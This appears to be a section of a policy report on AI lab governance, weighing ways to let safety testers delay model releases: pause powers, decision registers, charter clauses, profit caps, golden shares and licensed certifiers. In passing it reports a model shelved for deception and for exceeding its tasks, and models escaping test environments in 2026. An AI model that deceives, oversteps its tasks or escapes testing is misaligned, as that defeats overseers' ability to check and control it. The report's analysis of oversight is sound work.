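| First Claude held back, 2022 | Anthropic | Unsure of safety | Perhaps its lead in chatbots | Caution | None; the trust had no power yet |
| ChatGPT launched, 2022 | Management | Similar models already in use | None | Launch | Board not told, by Toner's account |
| GPT-4o launched, 2024 | Management | About a week of tests for catastrophic risks | None | Launch | None known |
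| Mythos restricted, 2026 | Anthropic | Skill at finding security flaws | General sales, later partly recovered | Caution | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra released, 2026 | Altman or his designate | Critical rating | A delay of about a month; restricted functions | Some of each | Committee's review; details not public |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, 2026 | Altman or his designate, under the framework | Deception; exceeding its tasks | An October launch | Caution | None known |
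| General releases paused, 2026 | Anthropic | Weak misuse filters | Some launches, for an undisclosed time | Caution | None known |
| Pretraining delayed, 2026 | Anthropic | No incident; higher standards | At least six weeks | Caution | None known |

Caution prevailed in most of these decisions and had at least some effect in all the recent ones. The last column has far fewer entries. The labs' managers made nearly all of the choices, so the table is better evidence that they sometimes choose to wait than that anyone can force them to.

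Even the first of those conclusions needs care, because outsiders see only some of the labs' decisions. Suppose testers at a lab ask for more time 20 times in a year, and managers agree five times and announce each delay. The public would see five delays and no refusals. The launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4o look bad partly because people talked about them afterwards, and a rushed launch that nobody talked about would be missing from the table. Much of the remaining evidence comes from the companies themselves, which choose what to call a safety decision.

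Every delay in 2026 also helped the lab itself. Restricting Mythos brought publicity, shelving GPT-6.1 spared customers an unreliable product, better misuse filters lower the risk of lawsuits, and better security protects the weights. So these cases can't show what a lab would do if waiting were expensive and benefited only people outside the lab.

Nobody knows what an ordinary corporation would have done with the same model and test results. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab with an effective guardian would delay a worrying model 60% of the time and an ordinary lab 40% of the time. Someone who started out 50% confident that a lab's guardian was effective would be about 77% confident after seeing three independent delays. But the delays of 2026 weren't independent, because the summer's escapes from test environments had frightened the whole industry. If the delays count as a single piece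 of evidence, that person would be only 60% confident.

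## Proposals for bringing the three interests together

Reformers want to rely less on managers' goodwill when a lab decides whether to hold back a model. They propose changing who can stop a launch, what a charter promises, what outsiders can see, who profits from a fast release, and who outside the company can intervene.

### Power to pause, and money to pay for it

Sharma, who works on international AI standards, proposes three tests for a lab's board. The first is whether the board has written down who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause should record their name and reasons before the release, so that a chief executive can't launch a model and justify it afterwards. The second is whether the company can afford to wait. Before the board approves a launch, the chief financial officer should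 work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer contracts, forecasts and pay. The third is whether people who bypass a safeguard face consequences.

Anthropic has enough cash to delay a release. According to Zinner, about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 30, or roughly $17 billion per 90 days. Promises to customers are a harder problem, because a lab that has sold a model for delivery on a fixed date may have to break a contract to finish its tests. The lab could reserve the right in every contract to delay delivery for safety tests, though some customers would want a lower price in return.

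The best objection is that people often don't use the powers they have. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore propose that each lab state whether anyone has used its stop mechanism or tested it under independent observation.

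They also propose a decision register. Before acting on a consequential decision, the lab would record who made it, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, and whether the lab could still reverse it. The lab would add the outcome later. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, while the public would get a summary naming the person who decided. The challengers' names would stay confidential, and their pay and promotion could not depend on the release going ahead. At OpenAI, such a register would have shown who resumed the tests in July.

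A lab could start a register next week without slowing down or revealing anything about its models' capabilities. But people who know their names will be on a decision may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge people by how they decided rather than by the outcome, and they admit that this only reduces the problem. They also concede that their theories don't show that the measures will work, and three of the four disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review.

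### Charter promises a court could check

*AI Governance*, an essay by the venture capital firm Variant, suggests that labs write missions a court could measure, because no fact could prove that a company had failed to "advance human well-being". For example, a charter could allow a lab to deploy frontier models only after completing a named safety evaluation. It would be much easier for a judge to decide whether the lab had finished the evaluation before launch than whether its directors had properly balanced profit and safety.

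Someone also needs the power to enforce the promise, and the company must not be able to remove that person. Ben & Jerry's independent directors lost their seats after Unilever spun off its ice cream business in late 2025, because the new owner decided they no longer qualified. Variant would attach the veto to a separate class of stock, because a Delaware company can't amend its charter to remove that class's rights without the class's consent. The drafting also has to cover other ways around the protection. A Delaware court let the advertising company The Trade Desk move its incorporation to Nevada on a simple majority vote because its two-thirds voting rule didn't mention such a move.

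Few companies protect their missions this way. Variant cites a 2024 study by Jens Dammann of all 19 public benefit corporations trading on US markets. Only four required a supermajority vote to weaken the mission, although 13 of the other 15 required one to change other parts of their charters.

An evaluation named in a charter can soon go out of date because models improve every few months. A charter written in 2023 might require a test that every model now passes. The charter could instead forbid a release until an outside evaluator, chosen by the mission guardian, had finished its tests and reported to the board in writing. A judge could check that the report existed, and the tests could change with the models. The clause would need a deadline so that a slow evaluator couldn't block a launch forever. Unless the guardian also had a veto, the clause would guarantee only that the board had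 the results, not that it acted on them.

Investors may pay less for a company with such limits, so Variant recommends adding them in stages. Anthropic has already sold its shares, and if its board proposed such a clause, the founders' 50.1% of general votes would probably pass it.

### Public records and independent staff

Not For Private Gain (2026) asks OpenAI to publish when and how its safety committee delayed models, how the committee learned of incidents, and how much money and staff the committee has. It also asks whether the foundation's board has its own lawyer.

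Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of vetoes. A veto count alone would be misleading, since a high number could mean a vigilant committee or a careless lab. Counting changed decisions would also include the delays that OpenAI's committee caused just by asking for more data.

They would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope the team had set in advance. If building time fell from 200 days to 100 while the review still took 90, the trend would be a warning that checking was falling behind, though neither figure would prove that a model was safe or dangerous. If the lab had also published a rule about what it must finish before a release, the testers wouldn't have to ask for their 90 days as a favor.

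Managers could respond to publicity by asking the committee to keep its objections informal. A detailed record might help attackers, so the lab could publish the existence and outcome of each decision and keep the evidence private. A record also doesn't stop a launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Sweden, where senior judges publish their opinion of a bill before parliament votes but can't block it. A government that ignores them has to do so in the open, where voters can object. Similar publicity would influence a lab only if it cared how its customers, investors or regulators reacted.

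NASA's approach to staffing is a useful model. A separate team, with its own managers and budget, checks software whose failure could kill astronauts. Staff on loan from OpenAI to its foundation would lack a separate budget and possibly separate managers.

### Profit caps and charities that own shares

In 2019 OpenAI capped what investors could earn and promised any returns above the cap to its nonprofit. For the earliest investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

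A cap on investors' returns can make them more careful. Suppose waiting would leave a lab worth $1 trillion for certain, while launching would give a 90% chance of $1.3 trillion and a 10% chance of nothing. Launching is worth $1.17 trillion on average, so investors who care only about the average would launch. If a cap limited their returns to $1.1 trillion, launching would be worth only $990 billion to them on average, and they would wait.

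However, a charity that receives everything above the cap would get nothing if the lab waited and $180 billion on average if it launched. The cap would therefore shift the incentive to gamble from the investors to the charity that is supposed to restrain them. The OpenAI Foundation's current 26% stake gives it better incentives in this respect than the old arrangement did, because the stake loses value if the company collapses. But the foundation also has a warrant that pays out only if the share price rises tenfold, which brings back some of the problem. Sending the excess to a charity with no say over releases would avoid this problem.

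Variant also objects to ordinary shares, because a guardian that owns them gains when the company grows. How much this matters depends on how much the guardian cares about everyone else. The table shows how far the tests must lower the chance of disaster before the guardian prefers to wait, using the earlier example of a delay that costs the company $1.7 billion and a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm.

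| What $1 of other people's losses is worth to the guardian | Guardian with no shares | Guardian with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.22 points | 0.26 points |
| 10 cents | 0.22 points | 0.55 points |
| 1 cent | 0.22 points | 1.3 points |
| Nothing | No reason to prefer either | 1.7 points |

The shares hardly affect the decision of a guardian that takes other people's losses seriously, but they largely determine the decision of one that mostly doesn't. Nobody can measure how much directors care about those losses, so it is safer to give them no shares. A guardian without shares would ignore what investors lose, so it would be somewhat more cautious than the threshold that is best for society, which was 0.37 points.

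Foundations that own companies have a good record in ordinary business. Research that Variant cites finds that their companies earn about as much as comparable ones, take less risk and survive longer. Novo Nordisk's foundation holds about 28% of the company's shares and 77% of the votes, though the foundation's mission rarely conflicts with profit. Hershey is a more worrying example. Variant praises its controlling trust for refusing takeovers, but also notes that the trust tried to sell the company in 2002 to diversify its holdings, and that Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to block the sale.

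In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a Public Benefit Fund that would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. After the first such rise, the fund would own 7% of a company worth 50% more, so its holding would be worth 2.1 times as much. The fund would be separate from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trust's members would still have no financial reason to want growth.

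Anthropic's 5% share fund could spread the company's profits widely, but it gives no one a reason to delay a dangerous model. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not said who would oversee it or receive the money. If one of Anthropic's own models caused a disaster, the fund's shares would also lose value just when victims needed help.

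### Pay tied to safety

A board could hold back part of executives' bonuses for several years and cancel it for anyone who had bypassed a safeguard. This would give executives a personal reason to wait and create the consequences that Sharma wants. Microsoft has based part of its senior leaders' pay on security goals since 2024.

Safety bonuses can easily reward the wrong thing. In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean, killed 11 people. Transocean's executives still received safety bonuses, and the company called 2010 its best year for safety because its measures gave a lot of weight to the rate of ordinary accidents. A lab that paid executives for a low number of reported incidents could get fewer reports without having fewer incidents. It would be better to base the bonus on whether executives followed the release procedure, which a board can check.

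Losing a $5 million bonus would also hardly influence founders. At Anthropic, a 1% rise in the share price adds more than $200 million to the wealth of each of the seven founders. Deferred pay could have more effect on the managers below them. For testers, a cash salary that doesn't depend on the launch or the share price would be simpler.

### A special share for the public

A "golden share" is a single share that can outvote all the others, usually on a short list of subjects. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, suggest that a purpose trust could hold one in an AI lab. A committee would run the trust, and its members would be either a representative sample of the public, drawn by lot, or people elected by those the company affects. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* describes a narrower version, in which the holder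 can use an "emergency brake" for specific violations of the mission.

A release committee would give people who bear the risk a direct say in model releases, which no lab gives them now. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the committee would answer to the public and could block a launch itself.

Forty people drawn by lot probably couldn't judge a test for deception within days. But they could decide in advance how much risk to accept, and halt the release if an independent evaluator reported that a model exceeded that level. They would also probably come from one country, so people in other countries would still depend on their goodwill. The Collective Intelligence Project acknowledges that investors are wary of purpose trusts.

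The R Street Institute argues that government shareholdings in technology companies have reliably led to stagnation and cronyism. That is a good reason to keep officials from holding the share, but it is a weaker objection to an independent trust with one power and no claim on profits. Politicians might still try to influence who sits on the committee.

Altman has floated a different idea, giving 5% of OpenAI to a wealth fund that pays dividends to the government and citizens. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the plan's incentives perverse. According to The Next Web, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warned against any arrangement that makes a government less willing to enforce safety rules because they might lower the value of its shares. A golden share is better in this respect because it lets its holder stop a launch without giving them any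 gain from one.

### Licensed certifiers and lawsuits

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* accepts that voluntary commitments and company policies are not enough. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an outside check that relies less on officials. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit labs every year. Joining would be voluntary. If a lab met the standards, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models couldn't sue it for damages. The lab would lose this protection if it broke the standards or acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

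Labs might look for the most lenient certifier. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would remove the protection from all its clients, including those that had done nothing wrong. A lab would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But if most of the leading labs used the same certifier, officials might hesitate to remove the protection from them all at once.

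The protection could also make labs less careful. Suppose misuse lawsuits accounted for $80 billion of the company's $100 billion loss in the example. With that liability, the tests would have to lower the chance of disaster by 1.7 percentage points before waiting made financial sense for the company. Without it, they would have to lower the chance by 8.5 points, so careful testing would depend on the certifier. Ball mentions a version that protects labs only when an incident does less than, say, $500 million of damage. That seems much better, because labs could still be sued over the worst incidents.

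Ball argues against relying on lawsuits and insurance alone. In the 1980s, he says, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, airplane makers and day care providers unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in lawsuits reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the US vaccine compensation program. He also points out that nobody sues a phone company when a customer uses the phone for fraud, though this comparison is weaker for AI agents, which can choose the victims and write the script. Ball would keep labs liable when their own models escape from tests, as OpenAI's did in July.

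Certifiers must also be independent. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying outside supervisors from a common fund, so that no lab pays the people who check it. They cite the 737 MAX, for which Boeing did much of the regulator's checking before two crashes killed 346 people. Ball suggests that certifiers' staff should sell their shares in labs and that the law should limit how many staff come from the industry.

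The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, finds that most of the measurement methods, danger thresholds and assessor institutions such a system depends on don't exist yet.

### What would happen to the 90-day request

Suppose the lab adopts the strongest proposal of each kind. Its testers still want 90 days, and the rival will still launch in 30.

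| Kind of proposal | Strongest version | Result for the request | Meaning of "reconciled" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A funded power to pause, with every override on record | The lab waits unless a named person overrides the testers | People inside the lab weigh the interests case by case |
| Purpose | A charter clause requiring an outside evaluator's report, with a guardian's veto | The lab waits if the evaluator needs the 90 days | A rule ranks the interests in advance |
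| Information | Public records, and guardians with their own staff | The guardian learns of the request and can check it | The guardian and directors weigh the interests case by case, with better evidence |
| Money | Guardians and testers without shares, and deferred bonuses for managers | The people deciding lose less by waiting, but shareholders lose as much as before | The same choice becomes best for more of the people involved |
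| Outside control | Certification before launch, required by law | Both labs wait if both models need more tests | An outside authority limits the choice |

The last row makes certification mandatory, whereas Ball would let labs opt out. Under his version, the rival could launch on day 30 without a certificate and accept the risk of lawsuits. A golden share could stop the first lab from launching, but not the rival.

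The charter clause is enough if the testers are worried about deception in this model. If they are worried about misuse that the rival's model would also allow, the clause could make the lab wait longer than is useful. The clause could be written to let the evaluator shorten the wait then, but the evaluator, not the lab's managers, should decide whether the two models are comparable.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that labs could start before there is a law by signing contracts that give an outside supervisor the power to stop a release. The contracts would take effect only once a set number of labs had signed, as some treaties do, so no lab would have to wait alone. But a lab facing an expensive stop could still withdraw, and an agreement among competitors that can delay products might need antitrust approval. A charter clause that covers only one lab's releases avoids the antitrust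 problem, and a lab could adopt it without waiting for its rivals.
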